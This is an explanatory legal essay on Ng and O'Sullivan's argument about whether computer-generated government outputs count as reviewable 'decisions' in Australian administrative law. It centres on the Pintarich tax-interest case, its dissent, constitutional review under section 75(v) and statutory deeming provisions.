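# Yee-Fui Ng and Maria O'Sullivan on when an automated output counts as a legal "decision"

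## What was the dispute over the tax office's letter?

Australian government agencies use computers to calculate debts, write to the public and, in some programs, settle a person's case without an official looking at it. Someone who thinks an agency has acted unlawfully can go to court, but the main federal statute for doing so gives a right to challenge a "decision". In *Deliberation and Automation* (2019), a peer-reviewed article in volume 26 of the *Australian Journal of Administrative Law*, Monash University legal scholars Yee-Fui Ng and Maria O'Sullivan asked whether an automated decision counts as a "decision" under that statute. Their case study is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia appeal judgment about a computer-generated letter and roughly a third of a million dollars in interest on unpaid tax.

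### Judicial review and the word "decision"

In judicial review, a court examines whether government action was lawful, not whether the official made the best choice. The second question is for merits review, in which a tribunal reconsiders the facts, law and policy and can make a new decision. The Parliamentary Education Office's *What is judicial review of a government action?* lists visas, citizenship applications and welfare payments as typical subjects of judicial review. An applicant who wins does not necessarily get the visa or payment, because the court overturns the unlawful decision and can make the agency decide again according to law.

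The usual federal route to judicial review is the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, or ADJR Act. A second route is section 75(v) of the Constitution. In *Revitalising Public Law in a Technological Era*, Ng, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) list three things an applicant must establish before the court has power to hear a case under the Act: that there is a decision, that it is of an administrative character, and that it was made under an enactment. "Administrative character" covers the handling of particular cases, but not the making of general laws or the judgments of courts. "Enactment" covers federal Acts, the regulations under them, and some other instruments. An applicant who fails on any of the three requirements cannot use the Act, even if the agency made a serious error.

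Parliament did not define "decision" in the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*. Section 3(2) only lists examples of what making a decision includes, such as granting or refusing a licence, imposing a condition or making a demand, and ends with "doing or refusing to do any other act or thing". Nothing in the list requires a human mind. But some of the grounds of challenge in section 5 presuppose a human, or at least a legal person. One ground is that "the person who purported to make the decision" had no jurisdiction to make it. The Act is still in force, and the Federal Register of Legislation dates the latest compilation to 29 September 2026.

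Judges have had to supply the missing definition. The leading attempt is the High Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990). After an inquiry into Alan Bond, a businessman whose companies held radio and television licences, the broadcasting regulator found that he would not be a fit and proper person to hold a licence and that the companies no longer were. Bond and the companies sought review of these and several other findings. Chief Justice Mason held that a reviewable decision is one for which a statute provides, and that it will generally be "final or operative and determinative" of the issue, at least in a practical sense. A conclusion that is only a step in the reasoning towards the final decision does not ordinarily qualify.

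On that test, the finding against the companies was reviewable because the broadcasting statute made it a precondition for suspending or revoking a licence. The finding against Bond personally was not reviewable, because the statute made no provision for it and the regulator had used it only as a step in its reasoning. Mason had a practical concern that if people could litigate every intermediate finding, they could break up the work of government into a series of court cases. The *Bond* test therefore determines which stage of a process a person may challenge. Because the regulator had clearly thought about Alan Bond at length, Mason did not need to consider outcomes that nobody had thought about.

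### From the tax bill to the letter

Joseph Pintarich had failed to file his tax returns on time for 2010 to 2013. He blamed a long and expensive divorce, during which a court-appointed trustee had taken control of his assets. On 10 November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) issued a statement of account for $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 was the tax itself, or "primary tax", nearly all of it for 2010. The other $335,000 or so was general interest charge (GIC), the interest that Australian tax law adds to unpaid tax.

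The Commissioner of Taxation can "remit" (waive) all or part of GIC. On 24 November Pintarich's accountant, Drew Smith, asked for full remission. The ATO gave the request to Ian Celantano, an authorised officer in its Hobart office. The Commissioner had delegated the power of remission to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and Celantano could exercise it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. He wrongly believed he was bound by an internal policy that set a ceiling of $75,000 on what an officer of his level should remit. At trial both sides came to accept that his legal authorisation had no monetary limit.

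Celantano and Pintarich spoke by telephone on 4 or 5 December, and they seem to have understood differently what they had settled. The Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), sets out both versions. Celantano's note from the time records that he wanted the primary tax of $821,762.75 in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charge". Pintarich remembered being told that if he could pay by February 2015 it would "all be over and done with", and replying "put it in writing so I can take it to the bank". Justice Tracey, the trial judge, thought the two versions could be reconciled if "over and done with" referred to the dispute about the primary tax. But the judge also found it conceivable that Pintarich had understood it to mean the whole debt, including interest.

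Shortly afterwards Smith rang Celantano back. In a note of that call, Celantano again wrote that the ATO would take the primary tax first while it reviewed the request about interest. If the note is right, Pintarich's own accountant had heard that the interest was still undecided.

The ATO sent the letter on Monday 8 December, using basic technology. Celantano had typed information into what he called a "template bulk issue letter", one of hundreds of such templates, and the system produced the text and sent it from another location. He did not read the letter before it went out. It had the Deputy Commissioner's signature block and the heading "Payment arrangement for your Income Tax Account debt". Under its terms, the ATO would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and this "payout figure" was "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge (GIC) amount". Celantano could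 not explain in court how the sentence about interest had got there. He said that he had not expected it and that it should not have been in the letter.

A payout of $839,115.43 would have saved Pintarich about $318,000 compared with the November statement. He showed the letter to his bank, ANZ, which lent him the money, and he paid the exact sum on the due date.

### The demands that followed

Meanwhile, the ATO's accounting system kept charging interest. The ATO sent further statements of account on 11 December, 7 January and 14 January, all before Pintarich paid, and each showed a larger balance than the last. The first put the total debt at $1,166,902. These statements count against the view that he had every reason to think the matter closed, and the ATO later relied on them.

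On 23 February 2015 Smith sent Celantano a copy of the letter and asked for an update. Celantano answered the same day that the remission request was still under review and that the agreement had covered only the primary debt. Smith replied within minutes that Pintarich could not borrow any more and that ANZ had lent the money only because of the ATO's letter. Ng and colleagues date the correspondence clarifying the letter to 2014, but the judgments date it to February 2015, after Pintarich had borrowed and paid, which was too late for the clarification to help him.

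In April Celantano wrote a memorandum addressing each statutory criterion. He recommended refusing to remit the interest that had accrued before the request, but remitting the interest accrued since because the ATO had been slow. A second Deputy Commissioner largely agreed and on 15 May 2015 demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. Smith asked for reconsideration. In August the same Deputy Commissioner refused, put the outstanding amount at $361,222.47, and told Pintarich for the first time that the December letter had been "issued in error".

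Pintarich applied again in October, while reserving the right to argue that he owed nothing. A different officer prepared the file. On 13 May 2016 the first Deputy Commissioner, whose name had appeared on the original letter, granted a partial remission rather than the full remission Pintarich believed he already had. In the reasons for the decision, the Deputy Commissioner acknowledged that the ATO had "erroneously advised" Pintarich that $839,115.43 would clear the debt and that he had borrowed money as a result, but added that the later statements of account should have alerted him.

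### Why Pintarich needed the letter to be a decision

Pintarich went to the Federal Court under the ADJR Act to challenge the May 2016 decision, which was partly in his favour. Justice Tracey opened the 2017 judgment by calling the case "a most unusual application". Pintarich argued that by 2016 there was nothing left to decide, not that the official had weighed the facts badly or treated him unfairly.

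Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, treats the 2014 letter and the partial remission of 2016 as two purported decisions. If the letter was a decision to remit the interest on condition that Pintarich paid by 30 January, he had met the condition and no longer owed the interest. The Deputy Commissioner could not then use the same power again to reach a less generous result, so the 2016 decision was *ultra vires*, or beyond power. If the letter was not a decision, the power remained unused until the ATO considered the interest, and Pintarich owed most of it. Both sides accepted this reasoning and disagreed only about whether the letter was a decision. Pintarich asked the court to set aside the 2016 decision and to declare that the Deputy Commissioner could not revoke the earlier one.

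The dispute was unusual because the taxpayer insisted that the tax office had made a decision, and the tax office denied it. People normally seek judicial review to have a decision set aside, while the agency defends it.

The power in question was section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953. Under it the Commissioner may remit all or part of the GIC. Where the charge arises from late payment, as Pintarich's did, the Commissioner must first be "satisfied" of one of several things:

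- the taxpayer did not cause the delay and took reasonable steps to limit its effects;
- the taxpayer did cause the delay but took such steps, and remission would be fair and reasonable given the nature of the circumstances;
- special circumstances make remission fair and reasonable, or it is "otherwise appropriate".

The last option is very broad, so an officer who wanted to help Pintarich would have had little trouble finding grounds to do so. But every option requires someone to be satisfied that it applies, and Celantano gave evidence that he had not considered the question when the letter went out.

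The word "decision" does not appear in section 8AAG, but both sides accepted that remitting interest requires a decision, so the outcome depended on the word's meaning. This also meant that the dispute was only indirectly about the ADJR Act. No one doubted that Pintarich could challenge the partial remission of 2016 under that Act, since a senior officer had approved it on the basis of a written submission. The parties disagreed about whether an official had exercised a power under tax law eighteen months earlier. Justice Tracey nevertheless thought it relevant whether the supposed 2014 decision would itself have been reviewable, and so drew on the *Bond* test. On appeal, all three judges found the cases on reviewability of little, if any, help, which makes it harder to draw a rule about the ADJR Act from *Pintarich*.

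Pintarich lost at first instance on 22 August 2017. Justice Tracey thought it "strained" to read the letter as a final settlement of everything Pintarich owed. The judge preferred to read the $839,115.43 as the primary tax plus the interest that would accrue between the letter and the due date. The figures give this some support, because the payout figure exceeded the primary tax by $17,352.68 and interest over the seven and a half weeks to 30 January would have been about $16,600. That estimate uses the $2,198.15 listed as a single week's interest in one of the January statements. The judge also held that Pintarich would have failed even on his own reading, because no one at the ATO had yet considered the request for remission.

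Pintarich appealed to a Full Court of three judges. At the hearing, the court raised two other possible arguments: that the letter and the payment made a contract, or that the Deputy Commissioner was estopped, meaning barred from going back on a statement on which Pintarich had relied. Pintarich asked for leave to add both, but the judges refused because he had not raised them at trial, where the Deputy Commissioner might have called different evidence to meet them. He could therefore argue only that the letter was a decision. All three judges disagreed with Justice Tracey about the letter and read it as Pintarich did, as an offer to accept the lump sum in full settlement of tax and interest. But he lost by two to one because, in the majority's view, no official had reached a conclusion about the interest. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

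## Why did the court require a mental process, and why did one judge disagree?

At trial, Pintarich argued that Celantano had decided, consciously or not, to remit the interest. In the Federal Court of Australia's 2017 judgment, Justice Tracey treated this as a question of fact about what had happened inside the tax office. The letter "may provide evidence that a decision had been made", the judge wrote at paragraph 45, but it "is not, itself, that decision".

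Tracey said at paragraph 50 that an official would have had to consider the application and the reasons for it, work out whether any part of section 8AAG applied, and be satisfied of having the authority to decide. Celantano did none of this. He wrongly believed the amount was beyond his authority, and he acted on that belief when he later sent a recommendation to a more senior officer. At paragraph 56, Tracey described what was missing as "a process of deliberation, assessment and/or analysis". The phrase echoes *Guss v Commissioner of Taxation* (2006), in which Justice Greenwood of the same court described the features of a decision under the ADJR Act.

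Taken literally, that standard is demanding. An official who grants an application without reading it has not deliberated, assessed or analysed anything. Lawyers would normally say the official had made a bad decision, which a court can set aside, but on Tracey's wording the official might not have made a decision at all. The majority on appeal reached the same result as Tracey with a less demanding test.

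### A conclusion and an outward act

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, the majority in the Federal Court of Australia's 2018 appeal judgment, began by accepting most of what Pintarich said about the wording of the letter. At paragraph 137 they pointed out that the letter's heading referred to his "Income Tax Account debt", which linked it to the November statement covering both tax and interest. The term "payout figure" suggested that he would owe nothing more. Although the letter did not mention the request for remission, they thought its reference to the interest was enough. At paragraph 140 they accepted that the letter, read naturally, communicated a decision to remit nearly all the interest if Pintarich paid on time.

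But in their view a letter can communicate a decision that nobody has made. They held in the same paragraph that a decision to remit under section 8AAG requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion". The letter supplied the objective manifestation, but the mental process was missing, because Celantano was the only delegate considering the request and Pintarich had not challenged the trial judge's findings about Celantano's state of mind.

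The majority accepted at paragraph 145 that Celantano had concluded Pintarich could have until 30 January to pay. They treated this payment arrangement as separate from the remission of interest and as needing its own conclusion.

The majority quoted Tracey's phrase about deliberation only among the findings showing that Celantano had not made up his mind, and did not make it part of their test. Under that test, an official who glanced at the file and thought "fine, waive it" would have reached a conclusion, however poor the reasoning. The majority also did not base the result on Celantano's failure to consider the statutory criteria. They said at paragraph 150 that this might be a further reason to find that there was no decision, but left the point undecided.

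### What Semunigus was about

The two-part test comes from Justice Finn's judgment in *Semunigus v The Minister for Immigration & Multicultural Affairs* (1999), a Federal Court of Australia case. Getachew Semunigus, an Ethiopian, had asked the Refugee Review Tribunal to overturn the refusal of a protection visa. On 12 June 1998 the tribunal member signed a decision against him and handed it to the registry staff. That afternoon his adviser sent further submissions, and the registry posted the decision six days later. If the tribunal had already made its decision when the submissions arrived, it was *functus officio*, meaning it had used up its power and could not reopen the case.

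Finn therefore had to determine when the tribunal made its decision. He held that making a decision involves "reaching a conclusion on a matter as a result of a mental process" and then an overt act that makes the conclusion final. On the facts, the tribunal had made its decision by the time the member handed over the signed document. No one doubted that the member had made up his mind. Finn limited his formula by introducing it with "For present purposes", having just warned that it was not useful to define exhaustively when someone has made a decision, because the context can matter.

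The later approvals of the formula have the same limitation. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Semunigus v Minister for Immigration & Multicultural Affairs* (2000), the appeal from Finn's judgment, neither party disputed the formula and all three judges endorsed it, but they disagreed about how to apply it. Justice Higgins thought the decision was complete once the registry had received and recorded it. Justice Madgwick thought the member could recall it until someone told the applicant or took an irrevocable step towards doing so. Justice Spender leaned towards Madgwick's view of the timing, but dismissed the appeal for other reasons.

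Twelve years later, the Federal Court of Australia approved Finn's statement again in *Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZQOY* (2012). A tribunal member had sent a decision to the registry through an electronic case system at 2.34 pm, and new documents arrived at 4.57 pm, before the registry had sent the decision out. The court held that the member could still have recalled the decision. Here too the member had finished thinking, and the argument was about whether the decision was final.

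The majority in *Pintarich* acknowledged at paragraph 143 that *Semunigus* had concerned the overt act, whereas their own case concerned the mental process. They still applied Finn's statement because they considered it an accurate description of what making a decision generally involves and saw no reason to exempt a decision to remit interest.

Older cases give some support for requiring a mental process. In the *Semunigus* appeal, Justice Higgins quoted *Evans v Friemann* (1981), in which Acting Chief Justice Fox described a person's making of a decision as "a mental process". Higgins also quoted Justice Northrop's judgment in *Ricegrowers*, from the same year, which required an overt act expressing conclusions that someone had reached by thinking. But *Ricegrowers* was about the meaning of "decision" in the ADJR Act, and the majority in *Pintarich* thought cases on reviewability under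 that Act were of little help. Finn's sentence, read literally, requires both elements, but the judges in the *Semunigus* litigation and in *SZQOY* used it to decide when a completed line of thought became final. None of them had to decide what happens when an official performs the act without the thought. The majority in *Pintarich* extended the formula to that situation with very little argument.

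Justice Kerr, who dissented, rejected the extension. He agreed that Finn had fairly described what a decision generally involves, but denied that the description could settle Pintarich's case. In most judicial review cases, he explained at paragraph 35, a person challenges an apparent decision as merely purported, meaning so defective in law that a court can set it aside. Judges in those cases explain how valid and purported decisions differ, and have no reason to explain what they have in common. Kerr thought Pintarich's case depended on what they have in common, since the tax office denied that the letter was a decision of any kind, valid or invalid.

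### Kerr's alternative

Kerr's main objection was that a decision does not have to match what its maker intended. A court order is a decision even if, by mistake, it fails to express what the judge meant. The "slip rule" lets judges correct such errors, and Kerr took it as recognition that a decision can differ from its maker's intention. He also asked what would have happened if Celantano had dictated a letter, received back a typed version with the wrong terms, and signed and sent it without checking. Kerr saw no difference between that situation and the actual case, and thought that in neither could the Deputy Commissioner disown the letter by pointing to what Celantano had been thinking.

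The dictation example is useful because it doesn't involve automation. The majority's reasoning seems to treat a typist's mistake the same way as a faulty template, since in both cases no one has reached the conclusion in the letter. The judges disagreed mainly about whether to identify a decision by what happened inside the agency or by how it appeared from outside, a question much older than automation.

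Kerr proposed, at paragraphs 51 and 52, replacing the mental-process requirement with an inquiry that depends on the facts and context. A court should ask whether the conduct arose within the agency's normal practices, and whether the outward act "would be understood by the world at large as being a decision". Under this test, a dog catcher who issued a tax demand would not have made even a purported decision. Kerr also considered it important that the officer had real as well as apparent authority, and that nothing would have put the recipient on notice of a mistake.

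Kerr thought Celantano met these conditions because the tax office had given him the request, he had full authority to grant it, and he deliberately used the office's ordinary system to produce a letter about it. The office argued that any remission would have been irregular on its face because of the conditions in section 8AAG. Kerr rejected this because neither Pintarich nor his advisers could have known from the broadest of those conditions that the remission was invalid.

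Kerr's application of the test is weakest on the condition about notice. He found nothing that should have alerted Pintarich, but the majority pointed to Celantano's note of the call in which he told the accountant that the interest was still under review. An adviser who remembered the call might have wondered why the figure was so close to the tax alone. But the letter came after the call and was in the Deputy Commissioner's name, so it could have replaced what Celantano had said. The bank presumably knew nothing of the call and relied on the letter when it made the loan.

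One objection to the comparisons with the slip rule and the dictated letter is that a judge whose order contains a slip has reached a conclusion on the issue and expressed it badly, whereas Celantano had reached no conclusion on the interest. Kerr's answer was that Celantano had reached one, which was to put off the remission request and meanwhile give Pintarich time to pay the tax. Kerr saw the remission request as the only matter before Celantano, and the payment arrangement as part of how Celantano dealt with it. Kerr therefore found it artificial for the tax office to treat the letter as its decision on the payment arrangement but not on the interest.

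Much therefore depends on whether Celantano's task involved one matter or two. If there was one, he reached a conclusion and the letter misstated it, as in the dictation example. If there were two, he reached a conclusion on only one of them. The majority's division fits Celantano's notes, which keep the payment and the remission separate, while Kerr's fits the letter, which combined them in a single payout figure. Neither side gave a general rule for separating one matter from another, although the result under the majority's test can depend on it.

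Kerr also argued more broadly that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" and has to allow for decisions made partly or wholly without human thought. At paragraph 45, he wrote that the expectation that a person will have thought about a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Agencies already relied on automated systems for decisions in bulk, and some statutes allowed a computer program to make decisions that were treated as the agency's own. He did not need this broader argument to find for Pintarich, because a human officer had handled the request and started the process that produced the letter.

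### The argument that the tax office did not run

Under Kerr's approach, an agency would not necessarily have to honour every mistaken letter. In *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002), the High Court accepted that a decision-maker can sometimes treat its own earlier decision as a nullity and decide again if that decision involved a jurisdictional error, a mistake serious enough to put it outside the decision-maker's legal power. The Deputy Commissioner could similarly have argued that Celantano had made a mistake, that the letter was only a purported decision, and that the office was free to reconsider the interest.

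The Deputy Commissioner did not make that argument. The tax office argued instead that there had been no decision, "purported or otherwise". Kerr declined to speculate about the reasons, which he said "may well have been sound", and held at paragraph 28 that the court could not find for the Deputy Commissioner on a ground he had disowned. Kerr had found that the letter was at least a purported decision, so on his reasoning Pintarich was entitled to win. If the tax office had argued the point, Pintarich might have won on the meaning of "decision" and still owed the interest.

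The difference would also have mattered to other people. An agency that relies on a jurisdictional error has to identify a legal error in what it did, which a court can test, whereas under the majority's rule it only has to show that its officer had not reached a conclusion.

### Two polo tournaments on one beach

Pintarich's best authority against requiring a mental process for every decision was *Polo Enterprises Australia Pty Ltd v Shire of Broome* (2015), a Western Australian case. Two organisations had applied for permits to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The shire granted one application, and the other applicant sought review of what it said was a refusal. Chief Justice Martin held that by granting the first application the shire had also decided to refuse the second, even if no one had considered refusing it. He said it would be wrong to read Finn's statement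 as requiring mental engagement for every decision in every context.

Kerr read *Polo Enterprises* as establishing that a person can make a decision without any explicit mental engagement. The majority distinguished the case at paragraph 148 on two grounds. First, the shire could not grant one application without rejecting the other, whereas Celantano could give Pintarich time to pay without waiving any interest. Second, *Polo Enterprises* concerned whether there was a "decision" for the purposes of review legislation, while *Pintarich* concerned whether an official had used a power.

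The first ground is persuasive. The shire had thought about the permit it granted, and the refusal necessarily followed from that, so the case does not fully support Kerr in finding a decision that no one had thought about. The second ground limits the majority's own reasoning. They accepted that Finn's statement "may not be applicable in relation to all issues", and so did not claim to define "decision" for every purpose. This left open the possibility that a court could find a reviewable decision where no one had a particular outcome in mind, even though the same facts might not amount to the exercise of a power.

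### Would it happen again?

The majority accepted that it might seem unfair for the Deputy Commissioner to go back on the letter after Pintarich had paid on time (paragraph 151), and that people might no longer be able to rely on letters from government agencies (paragraph 152). Their main answer was that the facts were "quite unusual" and that "This type of situation is unlikely to arise very often". They added that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a conclusion its officer had reached, and that this letter was open to more than one reading.

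Kerr doubted that such cases would be rare, because automated and human decision-making increasingly depend on each other. He added that if the bank had lent money it would otherwise have kept, the majority's result might put the tax office's interests ahead of those of the bank, a third party that was not in court. No one had argued this, and Kerr did not decide the case on it.

Neither side had figures on how often official letters go wrong. Huggins took Kerr's view and cited a journalist's 2017 list of 29 legislative provisions, from 11 federal agencies, that authorised computers to make decisions. The list shows how far automation had spread, but it does not measure the problem in *Pintarich*, where Parliament had not authorised a computer to decide anything and an ordinary template produced a sentence the officer did not expect. Celantano's use of a stock template without checking the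 result is more relevant. If other officers worked the same way, such mistakes were probably not so unusual, although most would involve much less money and never reach a court.

The majority's point about evidence is stronger than Kerr allowed. He warned against letting a decision-maker escape "simply by asserting" that the letter and the thought behind it differed. Celantano did more than assert it, since he treated the interest as undecided in his notes before the letter and in his email and memorandum after it. But evidence of what an officer was thinking comes largely from the agency, which may benefit from it, and the person who received the letter has little means of checking it.

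### Contract and estoppel

The law of contract or estoppel normally deals with this kind of unfairness, and Pintarich tried to add both grounds to his appeal after the judges raised them. Under contract law, the letter would be an offer that he accepted by paying. Under estoppel, his reliance on the letter would stop the tax office from collecting more.

The Deputy Commissioner argued, and the majority agreed, that such claims would have changed the trial substantially by requiring formal pleadings, disclosure of documents and further evidence. What the parties did after the letter could have been relevant to whether they had made a contract. For estoppel, Pintarich would probably have had to show that relying on the letter left him worse off, and the Deputy Commissioner might have called evidence or questioned witnesses about that. The point would have been open to dispute, because he had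 borrowed mainly to pay tax he owed anyway. Kerr thought the new grounds were "not without potential merit" but joined the majority in refusing them, so no judge ruled on whether either would have succeeded.

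## What do Ng and O'Sullivan argue, and does the argument hold?

Ng and O'Sullivan think the *Pintarich* majority made it too hard for people to challenge what government computers do. In the abstract of *Deliberation and automation*, they call for "a flexible, modern interpretation of existing administrative law principles", or else new principles, to deal with automation. On page 32, in a passage quoted by Huggins in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021), they criticise the majority for a "narrow conception of what constitutes a decision", which they say gives too little weight to people's ability to challenge unlawful government action.

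Ng and O'Sullivan explain the reasoning behind the complaint most clearly in their 2020 article with Moira Paterson and Normann Witzleb. Ng and colleagues distinguish decisions that officials make with a computer's help from decisions that a computer makes alone. An official who uses software still goes through a mental process, so under the majority's test there is a decision and a court can review it. When software produces the outcome alone, nobody goes through a mental process, so there is "unlikely to be a decision under the ADJR Act". An agency could then escape review under that Act by removing its staff from the process, which Ng and colleagues call a "perverse incentive" to automate. Ng repeats the argument in almost the same words in *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021).

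The claim about computer-assisted decisions is less secure than it looks. Celantano used a computer and had full authority to waive the interest, but the court still found no decision about the interest because he had not reached a conclusion on it. So a human official's involvement is not enough to make something a decision. Huggins warns that officials who trust a system, or are short of time, may approve whatever it produces. An official who approves 300 recommended refusals in an afternoon may have concluded that the system is reliable without reaching a conclusion about any of the 300 people. A glance at each file would probably satisfy the majority's test, but one click on "approve all" might not.

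### Why section 75(v) may not fill the gap

Someone who cannot use the ADJR Act can turn to section 75(v) of the Constitution. It gives the High Court jurisdiction when a person seeks one of three orders against "an officer of the Commonwealth": mandamus, which compels an official to perform a duty; prohibition, which stops an official from exceeding a power; or an injunction. The Federal Court can hear the same kind of case under the Judiciary Act. Section 75(v) does not contain the word "decision", so the mental-process requirement does not by itself prevent a claim.

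The difficulty is that a computer program plainly does not fit the courts' definition of an "officer". On pages 31 and 32 of the 2019 article, Ng and O'Sullivan point out that the courts have required an officer to be a formally appointed natural person and have excluded artificial persons such as corporations. The oldest authority that Ng and colleagues cite is *R v Murray* (1916), in which Justice Isaacs described an officer as someone whom the Commonwealth appoints directly and can remove, and who accepts an office and a salary from it.

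Ng and O'Sullivan suggested a way round this in 2019, which the 2020 article repeats. Even if nobody can sue over the computer's output, a court can review what an officer does in reliance on it. Their example is an official who deducts money from a pension after a computer has calculated that the pensioner owes a debt. This works as long as a human takes the next step. It does not help much if the agency has also automated the deduction, or if the software has refused a claim, because nobody has to do anything after a refusal.

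Mandamus looks more promising for refusals. If a statute requires a particular official to decide claims and no official has decided this one, the duty is still outstanding, and the applicant can name that official, a natural person, in court.

Ng and colleagues also doubt that the High Court would let the government defeat section 75(v) by replacing an official with software. They cite *Graham v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), in which the court refused to let Parliament withhold from judges the information they needed to review a minister's decision. This is a reasonable prediction about a court that guards its jurisdiction closely, but Ng and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain whether section 75(v) is available until a court rules on it.

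### Deeming provisions

Parliament can avoid much of the problem with a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official or agency. Differences between these clauses affect who can go to court and how.

Section 495A of the Migration Act, which Parliament added in 2001, lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under the Minister's control. The law treats the Minister as having made those decisions. Because the Minister is a natural person and an officer of the Commonwealth, an applicant can name the Minister in a case under section 75(v) of the Constitution. Applicants need that route because the ADJR Act excludes most visa decisions.

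Under section 66(2) of the Business Names Registration Act, by contrast, a program's decision "is taken to be a decision made by ASIC", the Australian Securities and Investments Commission. Ng and colleagues note that the clause does not mention an individual or require one to control the program. This omission hardly matters in an ADJR Act case, since ASIC is a legal person and is taken to have made the decision. It could matter a good deal in a section 75(v) case, because ASIC is a corporation and the applicant would have to find an individual inside it whose duty or conduct a court could examine.

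Deeming provisions also make automation easier. A parliamentary human rights committee was concerned that section 495A could extend to bridging visa decisions that involve a "public interest" test, which calls for judgement. The Minister replied that departmental programs did not exercise the Minister's personal powers. By 2020, the Department of Home Affairs had also dropped a plan to automate most visa processing. But Ng and colleagues point out that nothing in the section would stop a later government from automating such decisions.

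These clauses are also evidence about the meaning of "decision", but they can be read to support either side. Section 66(2) refers to a decision "made by the operation of a computer program". If every decision needed a human mind, the clause would have nothing to apply to, so Parliament evidently thought a program could make a decision. Justice Kerr cited section 66 as an example in his *Pintarich* dissent. An agency could answer that Parliament would not have needed the clause if a program's output already counted as an official's decision.

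### How much follows from *Pintarich*?

In the 2020 article, Ng and colleagues write that the majority in the Federal Court of Australia's 2018 judgment held that a decision under the ADJR Act "has to involve a mental process of deliberation". Ng wrote the same in 2021 and cited paragraph 140 of the judgment. But in that paragraph the majority was describing what is necessary for "a decision to remit GIC under s 8AAG" and did not mention the ADJR Act. "Deliberation" was the trial judge's word, and the majority's own test requires only a conclusion.

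At paragraph 149 the majority said the issue was whether the Deputy Commissioner had decided to remit the interest, and that cases about what the ADJR Act allows people to challenge gave "only limited, if any, assistance" on it. Kerr agreed, so all three judges thought they were answering a different question from the one Ng and O'Sullivan ask, which is whether an automated decision is a "decision" for the purposes of the ADJR Act.

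The facts of *Pintarich* also differ from automated decision-making. An officer typed information into a template, and the system produced standard text around it. The software did not assess Pintarich's reasons for paying late or compare them with the criteria in section 8AAG, and the tax office never meant it to. But when an agency builds a system to decide claims, people have usually settled in advance how it will treat each kind of case. A lawyer could argue that settling those rules is the mental process, carried out once and applied many times. One weakness is that the people who write the rules may have no legal power to decide claims, but *Pintarich* doesn't rule the argument out.

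The majority also did not deny Pintarich access to a court, since they heard his challenge to the 2016 decision. He lost the benefit of a letter in his favour. Ng and O'Sullivan worry about someone in the opposite position, who receives an unfavourable result from a computer and cannot get a judge to look at it.

Huggins accepts that the majority framed their ruling narrowly, around section 8AAG, but thinks they still set a broader precedent by applying a general statement about decisions to an automated system's faulty output. This argument has some merit, because using a statutory power and making a reviewable decision are normally the same event. A judge who has held that nobody refused a claim will find it awkward to then hold that there is a refusal to review. The majority conceded that their general statement might not suit every issue, but did not explain when it would not.

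Ng and colleagues also say, more cautiously and correctly, that the judgment "has cast doubt" on whether people can use the ADJR Act against automated decisions. A government lawyer can now make a respectable argument that there is no decision to review, which makes a case slower and riskier for the applicant, although the court did not hold that the argument succeeds.

### A benefit that software refuses

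Suppose a statute says that the Secretary of a department must grant a payment if satisfied that a claimant's income is below a limit. A woman applies. The department's software takes her income from another agency's records, counts part of it twice, and sends her a refusal in the Secretary's name. No official looks at the claim, and nothing in the statute deems the software's output to be the Secretary's decision.

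On the broad reading of *Pintarich*, there is no decision unless someone has reached a conclusion. Nobody reached one here, so the ordinary challenge under the ADJR Act fails at the start. But this does not help the department much, because if there was no decision, the Secretary has not refused the claim, and the woman can ask a court to make the Secretary decide it. She could seek mandamus, or use section 7 of the ADJR Act, which covers unreasonable delay by someone who has a duty to make a decision. She would then get a fresh decision, much as if she had won an ordinary judicial review case. However, she might not get a ruling that the software counts income wrongly, so the department could go on refusing other people for the same reason.

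On the narrow reading, *Pintarich* concerns only whether an official had exercised a particular power under tax law. A judge would then apply the High Court's test in *Bond* and ask whether the refusal was final or operative, at least in a practical sense. It was, because the woman had been told she would get no money. She could argue that the income figure was wrong and that the Secretary, the only person with the power to refuse her, had never considered the claim. Kerr's approach would probably produce the same result, since a refusal letter from the department's usual system looks like a decision to anyone who receives it.

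Suppose instead that the software misses part of her income and grants the payment by mistake, and a year later the department says that no official ever decided to grant it. This is much closer to what happened to Pintarich. On the broad reading, the department can disown the grant without showing that the law allows it to revoke one. The judgment may therefore be more dangerous for people who rely on a favourable result than for people who want to challenge a bad one, although Ng and colleagues stress the second group.

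It also weakens the "perverse incentive". An agency that automated to avoid making decisions would also give up lawful refusals and lawful debts. Governments have kept putting deeming provisions through Parliament so that computer outputs count as official decisions, the opposite of what one would expect from the incentive. And in 2019, when a welfare recipient challenged a debt from Robodebt, a scheme that used averaged income data, the Commonwealth agreed to orders that its demand was invalid. Ng and colleagues say only that the incentive "may" arise, and give no example of an agency that automated for this reason.

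Still, an agency could benefit in practice, even if it didn't plan to. Kerr observed at paragraph 44 that legally defective decisions often keep their practical effect until a court sets them aside. Most people who receive a refusal will believe it, and few will go to court to argue that their claim is still open.

If a deeming provision made the software's refusal the Secretary's decision, the broad and narrow readings of *Pintarich* would lead to the same result, because Parliament would have said that there is a decision and whose it is. The woman could use the ADJR Act and also section 75(v), since the Secretary is an officer of the Commonwealth. She could go straight to her complaint about the double counting. If the software had instead granted the payment by mistake, the department would have to identify a legal error or a power to revoke the grant, and could not simply say that no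 one had decided.

But a deeming provision does not make the decision lawful. If the statute required the Secretary to exercise a discretion, software with fixed rules would have skipped that step. Huggins cites Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court, who has argued outside court that using such software without human oversight could be a failure to exercise the discretion at all.

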